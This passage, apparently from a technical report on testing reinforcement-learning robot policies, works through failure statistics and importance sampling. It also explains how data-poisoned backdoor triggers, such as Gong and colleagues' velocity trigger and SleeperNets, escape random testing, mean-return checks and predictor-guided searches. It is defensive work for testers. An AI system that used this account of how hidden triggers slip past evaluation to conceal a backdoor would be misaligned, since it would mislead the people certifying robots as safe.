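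Among those states, they prefer the ones where many policies fail, because they want to find common weaknesses. A tester who suspects a backdoor should instead look for states where the trusted policies pass and only the new one fails. The trusted policies must not be trained on the same dataset as the new one, because every algorithm that Gong and colleagues tried was vulnerable on at least one of the four tasks.

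If the pattern exists only in the observation, the tester has to overwrite the observation at every step as the episode continues, because resetting the simulator is not enough. A reset can give the Hopper's joints the three velocities in Gong and colleagues' trigger, but the velocities change as soon as the robot moves. An image patch does not correspond to any physical state. The trusted policy can run from the same starting point with the true observation.

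Another possible reference is an estimate of the return from each action. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses estimates from an agent trained in the real target environment. It compares the chosen action with the best available one and accepts the choice if the difference in value is below a threshold. A low threshold flags actions that are only slightly worse than the best, and raising it limits the flags to more serious mistakes. Some threshold is necessary because two good policies often choose different actions, so a difference alone is weak evidence of a mistake.

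The estimates must also come from a reliable source. Estimates from the altered dataset will probably give the bad action a high value, and the policy's own estimates are no more reliable. Witty and colleagues found that their agent always overestimated how well it would do in off-policy and unreachable states, and the overestimates were largest where it played worst.

Finally, the tester can write a rule, such as never accelerating toward an obstacle closer than the braking distance. A rule doesn't require a second policy or an estimate, and an attacker cannot corrupt it through the data, but it covers only the mistakes its author anticipated.

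### CORE-RL's noise grid and what its certificate covers

CORE-RL combines the unified failure metric with a systematic set of test conditions. The tester first runs the policy without noise and rejects it if it fails too often. The tester then runs it in a grid of nine settings, which combine three levels of sensor noise with three levels of actuator noise. For random noise, the levels are 0, 0.05 and 0.1, as fractions of the full range of each reading or command. GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes at every setting and used an exact binomial formula to compute an upper bound on the failure probability from the number of failures. A setting passes if this bound is at most 5 percent, at 90 percent confidence for the whole grid. The settings that pass make up the policy's operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a client may use it.

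Only two of the 12 trained policies, four for each of three tasks, passed without noise. One was the SafetyAnt policy. It had no safety violations in 10,000 episodes, which gives an upper bound of 0.0004 on the probability of a violation. It failed at the task in 81 episodes, so the bound on unified failure was 0.0104, well below the threshold. With bell-curve noise, it passed only one of nine settings, the one with no noise. It passed seven of nine settings with a third type of disturbance, small bounded changes described as adversarial.

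Suppose someone altered the SafetyAnt policy to behave dangerously when it received a certain observation, and no episode in the grid produced that observation. As with Hopper policies A and B, the test results would not change, and the bounds would still be 0.0104 and 0.0004. This is an inference, since GS and colleagues did not test any backdoored policies.

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes a successful backdoor of this kind as nearly undetectable in testing until someone introduces the trigger. Bell-curve noise has no maximum, so in theory it could produce almost any set of readings, including the trigger. But if the trigger has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in each episode, 10,000 episodes are very unlikely to include it.

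More noise would not necessarily help. With sensor noise at 0.05, the SafetyAnt policy already failed at its task in 92 percent of episodes. If the noise occasionally set off a trigger, the few extra failures would be impossible to detect by counting.

A policy can also pass the 5 percent threshold despite a trigger inside the grid. If a trigger appeared in 3 percent of the noise-free episodes and always caused a failure, the policy's failure rate would rise from 0.8 to 3.8 percent. The upper bound would then be about 4.3 percent, and the policy would still pass. If those failures were safety violations, a separate count of violations would be about 300 instead of zero.

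### How often a planted trigger would appear by chance

It is possible to make a rough estimate of the exposure rate for a trigger whose form is known. Gong and colleagues' trigger for Hopper sets three velocity readings to their median values in the dataset. Suppose that each reading comes close enough to its median in 1 percent of steps, and that the three readings vary independently. All three then match in

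0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

of all steps, or one step in a million. An episode of 1,000 steps contains at least one match with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. A test of 100 episodes has roughly a 10 percent chance of including even one matching step.

The result depends heavily on how close a reading must be to count as a match. About 12 percent of episodes would contain a match if each reading matched in 5 percent of steps, but only one in a million would if each matched in 0.1 percent of steps. Gong and colleagues did not measure the tolerance, but they added small random errors to their triggers. Averaged over all tasks and algorithms, performance fell by 30.4 percent with the errors and 31.0 percent without them, so an exact match is not necessary.

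The independence assumption is also doubtful, because a hopping robot repeats the same movement and its joint velocities rise and fall together. If the usual hop passed through the trigger values, it would do so several times per episode, and the policy would probably have scored poorly in the normal tests. Several of the altered policies scored as well as the best clean one, which suggests that their normal hops rarely or never set off the trigger. The true rate could therefore be far below one match per 1,000 episodes.

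### Why the duration of the trigger matters

A chance match will usually last only a step or two. Twenty steps of Hopper take 0.16 seconds, and a hopping robot's joint velocities change considerably in that time, so it would be extremely unusual for all three to stay near their medians throughout.

Gong and colleagues showed how much this matters by presenting the trigger either in one continuous burst or as single steps at regular intervals. The table gives the average performance loss for the nine algorithms on the rescaled measure.

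| How the trigger appeared | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D | Carla-Lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One burst of 5 steps | 44.2% | 10.5% | 26.0% | 22.4% |
| One burst of 10 steps | 47.8% | 31.3% | 38.2% | 26.0% |
| One burst of 20 steps | 63.2% | 53.9% | 64.7% | 47.4% |
| One step in every 50 | 28.3% | 12.9% | 14.9% | 5.2% |
| One step in every 20 | 39.2% | 23.4% | 29.9% | 17.2% |
| One step in every 10 | 45.8% | 36.2% | 59.9% | 20.1% |

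The clearest case is Half-Cheetah, where the longest burst, 20 triggered steps in a row, reduced performance by 53.9 percent. Triggering one step in every 50 also gives 20 triggered steps in a 1,000-step episode, but reduced performance by only 12.9 percent. The robot can evidently recover from one bad action before the next.

One of the Half-Cheetah policies had a normal return of 4,555. A 5-step trigger lowered the average to 4,450, and a 20-step trigger lowered it to 1,924. If failure means a return below 3,000, the short trigger would probably cause few failures and the long one many. The conditional failure rate h therefore depends on how long the trigger lasts, so the tester needs to state the duration along with h.

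Hopper is easier to disrupt because one bad action can topple it. The policy trained by behavior cloning lost 62.5 percent of its performance when the trigger appeared for one step in every 50. A brief chance match with the trigger could make Hopper fall under that policy, although the experiment does not show how often a single triggered step would be enough.

For most of these policies, then, the figure of 1 episode in 1,000 overstates the exposure rate q, which counts only episodes where the trigger lasts long enough to matter. Noise that changes at every step hardly raises q, since it almost never holds three readings in place for 20 steps. A simulated fault that freezes the sensors does, but if the tester freezes them at a random moment, all three readings will be close to the trigger values only one time in a million, on the same assumptions as before. To test this trigger properly,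 the tester would have to choose the frozen values.

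## How many episodes it takes to see or exclude a conditional failure

Once the tester has fixed a failure rule and a test distribution, every episode either passes or fails, and the failure probability p is a definite but unknown number. An episode passes with probability 1 − p. If the episodes are independent, the probability that all n of them pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

In the earlier example of a Hopper that receives random shoves, p was 0.0016, so the probability of seeing no failures in a 100-episode test would be 0.9984¹⁰⁰, or 85 percent.

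To push that probability down to some small value δ, the tester needs

n ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − p)

episodes. With δ = 0.05, the shoved Hopper needs 1,871. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3, so the requirement is about 3/p episodes. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure probability after a clean test. If n episodes all pass, the tester can exclude any failure probability above 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, at 95 percent confidence, because it would produce that result less than 5 percent of the time. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the same bound. The last column of the table shows how likely each episode budget is to miss a failure that occurs in 1 episode in 10,000.

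| Episodes, all passed | Failure probabilities excluded at 95% confidence | Chance of no failure if p is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | above 25.9% | 99.9% |
| 20 | above 13.9% | 99.8% |
| 50 | above 5.8% | 99.5% |
| 100 | above 3.0% | 99.0% |
| 200 | above 1.5% | 98.0% |
| 10,000 | above 0.03% | 36.8% |
| 300,000 | above 0.001% | practically zero |

"Excluded at 95 percent confidence" describes how often the method is wrong, not the probability that the policy is below the limit, which also depends on what the tester believed beforehand.

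Uesato and colleagues make an error in their appendix that could be copied into a test plan. They state that if a policy fails with probability p per episode, the chance of seeing no failure in 2/p episodes is more than 50 percent. By the limit they quote just before this, in which (1 − p)^(c/p) approaches e^(−c), the chance is e^(−2), or about 13.5 percent. It is 37 percent after 1/p episodes and 50 percent after about 0.69/p. The arithmetic in their main text is correct. For a simulated humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes, they calculate that a tester would need over 300,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall.

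### When some episodes fail

The familiar margin of error for a proportion is useless at zero failures. It depends on the square root of (observed rate) × (1 − observed rate) ÷ n, which is zero after a clean test of any length, even one of five episodes. The Clopper–Pearson bound avoids this problem and covers any number of failures. If k of the n episodes fail, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly δ:

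Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to k.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n episodes fail. With k = 0, only the term (1 − p)ⁿ remains, which is the zero-failure formula. Statistical software can compute the bound directly as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

For small p, each failure raises the 3 in the rule of three. The 95 percent bound is about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two, 10.5/n after five and 17/n after ten. One failure in 10,000 episodes therefore gives a bound of about 0.047 percent.

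GS and colleagues list how many episodes a tester needs to show, at 90 percent confidence, that a policy fails at most 5 percent of the time. The tester needs 45 episodes if none fails, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 306 if ten fail. With 100 failures, the tester needs 2,275 episodes, because the observed failure rate is then 4.4 percent and the tester has to distinguish that from 5 percent.

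A single failure proves that the policy can fail, but it is weak evidence of how often it does. After one failure in 100 episodes, the lower and upper bounds on the failure rate are 0.05 and 4.7 percent, almost a hundredfold range. For a tester looking for a trigger, the recording of that episode is more useful than the estimate, because the tester can replay it, look for the condition that caused the failure and then present that condition on purpose.

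### Rare exposure and unreliable triggers

If only the trigger causes failures, p = q × h, so the tester needs about

n = 3 ÷ (q × h)

episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

| Exposure rate q | h = 1 | h = 0.5 | h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 6 million | 30 million |

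Halving q or h doubles the number of episodes random testing needs, but almost all of those episodes are needed because the trigger is rare. If the tester already knew the trigger and could put it into every episode, a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure would take 2 episodes with h at 0.8, 5 with h at 0.5 and 29 with h at 0.1. With h at 0.5 and q at 1 in 10,000, random testing needs 60,000 episodes for the same chance.

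A test with no failures also limits only the product of q and h. After 10,000 episodes without a failure, q × h is at most 0.0003. That result is consistent with a trigger that appears in 3 episodes in 10,000 and always makes the robot fall, and also with one that appears in 1 episode in 100 and causes a fall 3 percent of the time. The two policies look equally reliable in the test, but anyone who can present the trigger at will can make the first one fall every time.

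### What robot testers currently run

Trial counts in robotics are mostly near the top of the first table. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 methods for controlling robot hands. Among the 39 papers that reported the number of real trials per task or condition, the most common number was 10 and the median was 15. Nineteen papers with real-robot experiments did not report how many trials were run.

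Episodes are easier to run in simulation than on hardware, but episode counts are not always much larger. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) tested robot-arm policies on 120 simulated tasks with 10 episodes each, and they recommend at least 100 per task to draw conclusions about a single task. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) reports 50 episodes per task on one widely used set of tasks and 300 per task on another. According to Abuelsamen, a team at the Toyota Research Institute used 50 episodes on hardware and 200 in simulation for each combination of task, policy and condition.

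These budgets are reasonable for estimating a success rate or comparing two policies. Abuelsamen proposes about 100 real trials per rate because that reduces the margin of error to 10 percentage points. Gao and colleagues calculate that telling a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes about 356 trials per policy. The same budgets are too small to rule out rare failures, since a hundred trials without a failure exclude only failure probabilities above 3 percent.

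A test can produce a stable overall score while establishing little about each task. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) repeatedly sampled six episodes per task variant from a pool of 2,700 episodes, 50 for each of 54 variants. The overall score averaged 34.59 and stayed between 30.65 and 38.51 in 95 percent of the samples. That may be precise enough for a ranking, but if all six episodes of one variant succeed, they exclude only failure probabilities above 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

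Methods that make an average more precise can move episodes away from a rare trigger. *JustRUA* (2026) describes an evaluation set of 111 episodes for 42 tasks, with more repeats for tasks whose scores vary most between layouts. The overall score varies less than it would with three episodes per task, which would take 126 episodes. But the tasks that the policy completes reliably get the fewest repeats, and a rare failure on one of those would be the hardest to notice. A single successful episode excludes only failure probabilities above 95 percent.

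GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes at each noise setting, which is enough to exclude failure rates above 0.03 percent when nothing fails. Simulation makes tests of this size practical. Uesato and colleagues ran 8 million humanoid episodes in 231 processor-days, or about 35,000 episodes per processor per day. Physical robots are far slower. Gao and colleagues describe AutoEval, an automated station where a real robot arm completes about 850 short episodes a day with three human interventions. At that speed, 30,000 episodes would take five weeks and 300,000 would take almost a year.

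### Counting failures or watching the mean

The Hopper policy that Gong and colleagues trained by behavior cloning had a return of 3,544 without the trigger and 699 with it. Assume again that the trigger appears in 1 episode in 10,000 and that returns otherwise have a standard deviation of 100. If a return below 3,000 counts as a failure, almost every triggered episode fails and almost no normal one does. A tester then needs about 30,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, or about 16,000 for an 80 percent chance.

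The trigger lowers the mean by 0.2845 points. A one-sided test that raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time and notices a real drop 80 percent of the time needs about

((1.645 + 0.842) × standard deviation ÷ drop)²

episodes, where the two constants come from the bell curve. This gives 764,000, and the extra spread from the triggered episodes raises it to roughly 800,000. At the same 80 percent chance of detection, the mean needs about 50 times as many episodes as the count.

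The gap widens as the trigger becomes rarer, because the number of episodes needed grows with 1/q for counting and with 1/q² for the mean. At an exposure rate q of 1 in 100,000, counting takes 300,000 episodes and the mean takes about 76 million.

Even these figures understate how many episodes a test of mean return needs, because they assume the tester knows exactly what the policy would score if it were clean. If the tester has to measure that baseline on a clean policy, each policy needs about 1.6 million episodes. The clean policy would also have to be otherwise identical to the one being tested, and a buyer does not have such a policy. The four altered policies that looked normal in Gong and colleagues' tests differed from one another by up to 34 points, more than a hundred times the drop the tester is trying to detect.

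Counting failures works this well only when ordinary failures are very rare. Suppose the robot also falls in 1 normal episode in 1,000. The tester now has to notice a rise from 10 failures per 10,000 episodes to 11, which takes about 640,000 episodes, nearly as many as testing the mean takes. Looking at the failures individually helps. In 30,000 episodes there would be about 30 ordinary falls and 3 triggered ones, and a person could watch all 33 recordings in a few minutes. If the triggered falls look different, for example if the robot applies full torque at every joint just before falling, counting regains its advantage over the mean.

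### Episodes that depend on one another

Both the zero-failure formula and the Clopper–Pearson bound require independent episodes. GS and colleagues met this requirement by resetting the simulator before each episode and drawing a new starting state and new noise. A tester can easily violate it by accident. For example, if 100 parallel simulators start with the same random seed, a deterministic policy produces the same episode 100 times, which provides only one episode's worth of evidence.

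Jobs within a long uninterrupted run may not be independent, which makes it harder to judge how much evidence they provide. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) describes simulated factory robots that do one job after another without a reset, so each job starts from whatever state the earlier jobs left behind. It recommends treating the run as the unit of evidence or accounting for the dependence in some other way. Suppose a tester carries out 100 runs of 50 jobs each and all 5,000 jobs succeed. If the jobs were independent, the result would exclude failure probabilities above 0.06 percent per job. But if the trigger is fixed for a whole run, like the floor surface, the tester has sampled it only 100 times, and the result excludes only triggers that cause failures in more than 3 percent of runs.

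For the same reason, longer episodes do not increase n. They may raise q by giving the trigger more opportunities to appear, but as Gao and colleagues point out, an episode of 1,000 steps is still one trial.

*Beyond Reconstruction* reports 50 episodes per task for a task set that comes with 50 fixed starting states, and the researchers ran one episode from each. If the policy and simulator are deterministic, running the list again adds no information. The bound of 5.8 percent applies to other starting states only if the 50 are a random sample of them.

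### Stopping early and trying again

The formulas also assume that the tester chose n in advance. GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by adding episodes only while a pass is still possible. A natural way to do this with their own list gives less than 90 percent confidence overall, although each check reaches that level by itself. The tester would pass the policy after 45 episodes if none has failed, otherwise continue to 77 and allow one failure, then to 105 and allow two, then to 132 and allow three. A policy that fails just over 5 percent of the time has a 10 percent chance of passing the first check and a 20 percent chance of passing at least one of the four.

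A simple remedy is to plan the checks beforehand and divide the permitted error among them. With four checks at 2.5 percent each, a policy would need 72 episodes without a failure to pass at the first check, instead of 45. Sequential tests, which let a tester stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient, control the error more efficiently. Gao and colleagues cite one that compares two policies with up to 32 percent fewer trials and no higher error rate, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to scores other than pass or fail. If the plan allows no failures, a tester can safely reject a policy at its first failure, because stopping then can never turn a fail into a pass.

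Repeated submissions have the same effect as repeated looks. Suppose the acceptance rule passes a policy at the limit 5 percent of the time, and a vendor submits ten versions, all at that limit. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The tester should therefore record every version and every test, including tests stopped early because of an apparent glitch.

### Many test settings

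A tester who checks several noise levels, layouts or opponents gets a separate bound for each, and each bound has its own chance of being wrong. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error δ by the number of settings, m. All m bounds then hold at the same time with probability at least 1 − δ, even if the results in different settings are related.

Correcting for the number of settings adds relatively few episodes per setting. In the grid of nine settings that GS and colleagues used, 90 percent confidence overall requires 98.9 percent for each setting. This raises the zero-failure bound from 2.3/n to 4.5/n, so each setting needs about twice as many episodes. With 1,000 settings and 95 percent overall confidence, the bound is still only 9.9/n, compared with 3/n for a single setting. The total grows mainly because each setting needs its own episodes, so 1,000 settings require about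 3,300 times as many episodes as one.

The tester can avoid this by choosing a setting at random for every episode and calculating one bound for the mixture. That requires no correction, but the bound applies only to the average over the settings. If none of 10,000 such episodes fails, the average failure probability is at most 0.03 percent, but one setting in 1,000 could still have a failure probability of 30 percent.

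### A deployment unlike the test

Every bound so far applies to the test distribution. If the trigger is 100 times as common in use as in the test, a bound of 0.03 percent becomes 3 percent. A tester who knows roughly how often a condition appeared in the test, q, can also bound h, the failure rate when that condition is present. If the condition appears in 1 test episode in 1,000 and 10,000 episodes pass without a failure, q × h is at most 0.0003, so h is at most 0.3. This limit still holds if the condition becomes more common in use, provided that it affects the policy in the same way. For a condition that nobody has thought of, q is unknown, so the tester cannot bound h this way.

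In software engineering, the operational profile is the mix of conditions expected in use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes a method that divides the possible inputs into cells, estimates how often the software fails in each cell and how often each cell will occur in use, and combines the estimates. The method can correct for a test that visited the cells in the wrong proportions, but its result is only as accurate as the estimated profile. It also assumes that the estimates are independent, which its developers call "hard to justify in practice".

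The scale of the deployment also matters, because a fleet that completes 100,000 episodes a day could have 30 failures a day and still be within a 0.03 percent bound on failure probability.

### The classical limits

Engineers of life-critical software have long faced this problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability such software needs. A common target for airliners is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this at 95 percent confidence takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 34 years.

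Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. Reliability growth models extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but they still require too much testing. The other approach is to run several separately written programs side by side, which helps enough only if they fail independently, and independence is very hard to verify. Independence would be especially doubtful for policies trained on the same altered dataset, since one trigger can make several of them fail, as it did in Gong and colleagues' Hopper experiments.

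Simulation weakens one part of this argument. At the speed of the humanoid experiments mentioned above, 3 billion episodes would take about 240 processor-years, which a cluster of 10,000 processors could finish in nine days. But if the simulator misrepresents one contact between foot and floor in a way that matters once in a million episodes, we can infer very little about the robot from a bound of one in a billion obtained in simulation.

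Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Their analysis was Bayesian, which means that it starts with a probability distribution for p, called the prior, and updates it as results come in. Suppose the tester begins by considering every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n clean episodes, the probability that the next m are also clean is

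(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1).

When m equals n, this probability is about one half. A policy that has passed 100 episodes has only an even chance of passing another 100, and the same is true for 10,000. Observed success therefore supports predictions over about the same number of further episodes, not a thousand times as many. Littlewood's later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, described the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

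### How prior evidence can reduce the count

Few testers consider every value of p equally likely. They may know who trained the policy, where the data came from and how similar policies have behaved. A Bayesian analysis can use this knowledge, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the approach to autonomous vehicles.

Suppose the tester is 90 percent sure that the policy never fails in the test distribution and thinks that otherwise it fails in 1 episode in 10,000. To become 95 percent sure, the tester needs about 7,500 episodes without a failure, a quarter of the 30,000 that the rule of three requires. A tester who starts at 50 percent needs about 29,400, almost the same as the rule of three. A tester who has reason to suspect the policy and starts at 10 percent needs about 51,400, so prior evidence can also increase the count.

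The reduction in episodes depends on the assumption that a good policy never fails. Suppose the tester will say only that there is a 90 percent chance that p is at most 1 in 10,000. In the least favorable case consistent with this, a good policy fails at exactly that rate and a bad one fails very slightly more often. Clean episodes are then almost equally likely under both, and the tester remains 90 percent sure however many episodes pass. The prior helps only if the tester has reason to believe that good policies fail clearly less often than 1 in 10,000.

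The need to assume independent tests is less of an obstacle. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that a Bayesian assessment does not require this assumption, so a tester can include doubts about independence in the analysis.

The evidence behind the 90 percent matters more than the calculation. If the figure rests on the vendor's own 20,000 clean episodes, it tells us nothing about a trigger that could not have appeared in them. The vendor's good record with earlier policies has the same problem if the only evidence for it is that those policies passed similar tests. Control over the training data and the training run is better evidence because it affects whether anyone could have planted a trigger, although it does not rule out accidental triggers.

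## Estimating small failure probabilities with fewer episodes

The rule of three assumes that the tester draws episodes at random from the test distribution. With importance sampling, the tester runs dangerous conditions more often and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. This can reduce the number of episodes needed by a factor of hundreds, but the reduction depends on knowing roughly where the policy fails.

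### Weighting the episodes

Let P(x) be the probability of a condition x under the test distribution, where x could be a starting state or a particular shove. The tester chooses another distribution Q, the proposal, and runs n episodes under conditions from Q instead. Each episode gets a weight,

w(x) = P(x) ÷ Q(x),

which is below 1 for conditions that the proposal makes more common and above 1 for those it makes rarer. The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed episodes, divided by n.

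This estimate is unbiased, which means that it is correct on average over many repetitions of the test. If the policy fails with probability f(x) under condition x, the expected contribution of that condition is

Q(x) × (P(x) ÷ Q(x)) × f(x) = P(x) × f(x),

and the sum over all conditions is the true failure probability p.

In the earlier Hopper example, q was 0.002, h was 0.8 and p was 0.0016. Suppose the trigger is a hard shove, and the tester changes the simulator so that half of all episodes contain one. Each episode with a hard shove then has a weight of 0.002 ÷ 0.5 = 0.004, and each of the others has a weight of 0.998 ÷ 0.5 = 1.996. In 1,000 episodes, about 500 contain the shove and about 400 of those end in a fall, so the estimate is about 400 × 0.004 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0016.

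The standard error of this estimate is about 0.00006, or 4 percent of p. A thousand ordinary episodes would contain one or two falls and give a standard error of 79 percent of p. The tester would need about 416,000 ordinary episodes to match the weighted test.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for the variance that shows what makes a proposal good:

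variance = (p² ÷ n) × (1 − r + D) ÷ r.

Here r is the share of proposal episodes that fail, and D measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different failures. In the Hopper example, r is 0.4, and D is 0 because every fall has the same weight. A good proposal makes failures common and raises all their probabilities by the same factor.

Often the outcome also depends on chance events that the tester does not control, such as the policy's own random choices. For this case, Uesato and colleagues proved that the proposal with the lowest variance is proportional to P(x) × √f(x). If two conditions are equally likely under P, one in which the policy fails 1 percent of the time should be sampled a tenth as often as one in which it always fails. The tester does not know f and has to estimate it.

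### How a precise estimate can be wrong

The estimate is unbiased only if the proposal can produce every condition under which the policy might fail. This support condition requires Q(x) to be above zero wherever P(x) × f(x) is above zero.

Suppose the same Hopper policy has another weakness that the tester does not know about. A light shove from behind occurs in 1 episode in 100 and always makes the robot fall, so the true failure probability is 0.0116. A tester who believes that only hard shoves matter delivers a hard shove in every episode. After 1,000 episodes, the estimate is about 0.0016, with a standard error of 0.000025. The true value is about seven times as high, and running more episodes would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate. If the tester had concentrated on a kind of shove that the policy handles well, the estimate and its standard error would both be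 zero.

Meeting the support condition is not enough to prevent this. The tester could make the estimate unbiased again by replacing 1 hard shove in 100,000 with a light one. Each light shove would then have a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.00001 = 1,000. But 99 percent of 1,000-episode tests would still contain no light shove, and their estimates would stay near 0.0016. When a test contains one, the estimate jumps to about 1.0016, which is impossible for a probability. Lipkis and Agogino warn in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* that the variance can push an estimate outside the range from 0 to 1.

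The usual diagnostics do not help, because the tester computes them from the same episodes. One diagnostic, the effective sample size (Σw)² ÷ Σw², equals n when all the weights are equal. They are equal in the tests without a light shove, so the effective sample size is 1,000, the maximum possible. The true value of D is about 59,000, but the tester would measure it as 0. Yang and colleagues show the same problem in a toy example, where most samples missed the neglected region and severely underestimated D.

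### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

In the founding study for learned policies, Uesato and colleagues tested the simulated humanoid mentioned earlier and a racing car that had to avoid the walls. The condition x was the humanoid's starting pose, from a pool of 60 million, or the shape of the car's track, described by 12 numbers. They did not control any later randomness.

Building a proposal required knowing which conditions were dangerous. But the humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so collecting enough falls to learn a pattern would have taken far more episodes than its training, which took slightly under 300,000.

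They solved this by learning from weaker versions of the same policy, which had failed much more often during training. Using episodes the training program had already recorded, they trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the policy's actions. They left out the earliest episodes, when the policy failed constantly, and kept the last 200,000 for the humanoid and the last 150,000 for the car.

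To find a failure, they drew 10,000 random poses (or 1,000 tracks), ran the policy only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed. To estimate the failure rate, they used the predictor as a filter:

1. Draw a condition at random from the test distribution.
2. Keep it with a probability that rises with the predicted risk f, ideally √f, and otherwise draw again.
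3. Run the policy on the conditions that remain, and divide each failure by its √f.
4. Average the results, and multiply by the average of √f over a very large number of random conditions.

The last step uses only the predictor, so it needs no further episodes. The table shows how many episodes each approach needed. The search figures are medians over five policies, and the estimation figures are the number of episodes needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95 percent of the time.

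| Task | Find a failure, random | Find a failure, predictor | Estimate the rate, random | Estimate the rate, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |

Finding a humanoid failure took 77 hours on average with random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train it. Selecting from more candidate poses per episode reduced the median number of episodes needed, from 173 with 1,000 candidates to 33 with 10,000 and 11 with 100,000.

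Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the starting poses that had caused falls during training. This took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. For one of the five humanoids it found none, because the policy had learned to handle those poses while remaining vulnerable to others.

Estimating the humanoid's failure rate took about 450 times as many episodes as finding one failure, because an estimate has to cover every way of failing, while a search only has to find the easiest. Uesato and colleagues take the accuracy of their estimates as evidence of good coverage, because a neglected kind of failure would have produced enormous weights. Their reference was solid, since it came from 20 million random humanoid episodes. But accuracy within a factor of three is a loose standard, because a method that missed half of all failures could still meet it.

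The estimates were good enough to choose between policies. Of the 50 saved versions of the humanoid policy, 36 never failed in random testing, so random testing could not rank those 36. The version chosen with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

### Do weaker versions share a planted trigger?

The method assumes that weaker versions of the policy fail in the same situations as the final one, only more often. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the failures are completely different. The assumption is plausible for many accidental triggers. For example, a pose that occasionally makes the fully trained humanoid fall probably made it fall more often halfway through training.

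A planted trigger need not have this history. If an attacker adds the hidden behavior to a finished policy, as in the case that Ma and colleagues consider, every earlier version lacks it. In the SleeperNets attack, the earlier versions may well have learned the behavior, but the attacker edits the records only after each episode. The episodes themselves never contained the trigger, so the log contains no failures that a predictor could learn from. A buyer who receives only the final policy has no earlier versions, and training some from clean data would not reproduce the trigger.

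The predictor would then rate the trigger as safe, which makes the test worse than random testing. Suppose 1 starting condition in 10,000 contains the trigger and always leads to failure. The predictor gives these conditions a failure probability f of 0.0001, so √f is 0.01, while the average of √f over all conditions is 0.05. The trigger then comes up a fifth as often as in random testing. The chance that 15,000 episodes include it is 26 percent, compared with 78 percent for random episodes. The search for a single failure does even worse, because it always runs the most dangerous-looking of 10,000 candidates and so almost never tries one that looks safe.

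Two features of the original design offer some protection. The humanoid predictor raises its estimate for poses that differ from its training data, so it could flag a bizarre trigger, but not one made of ordinary values. Uesato and colleagues also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, so that the search never needs more than twice as many episodes as random testing alone. If the predictor rates a trigger as safe, almost all the chance of finding it comes from the random tests.

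If the trigger appears later in the episode, like the three velocity readings in Gong and colleagues' Hopper attack, the starting pose may contain no information about it, and the predictor then cannot make the trigger more common. The estimate is still unbiased because the later randomness follows its usual distribution.

### Changing what happens during an episode

To reach such triggers, the tester has to alter the probabilities of events at each step. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerated Policy Evaluation with Adaptive Importance Sampling*, treat the environment's randomness as a second agent that decides what happens next. Their method learns J(s), the probability of eventually failing from state s, and makes each possible next state more or less likely in proportion to

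true probability × J(next state) ÷ J(current state).

If J were exact, every episode would end in failure with the same weight, and the estimate would have zero variance. A small minimum keeps every possible event in the proposal distribution.

In a grid world where lava could move into the agent's path at any step, the failure probability was about 0.004. The method needed 552 episodes to estimate it, compared with 19,306 for random testing. The guided episodes were longer, so the number of simulated steps fell only about ninefold. At a simulated road intersection with a crash rate near 0.06, the method did about as well as random testing. When the crash rate was near 0.001, the method made crashes 90 times as common and reduced the variance.

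The method requires the exact probability of every transition, which the builder of a simulator may know but the tester of a physical robot does not. It also learns J from past episodes, so J contains no information about a trigger that has not yet appeared in them.

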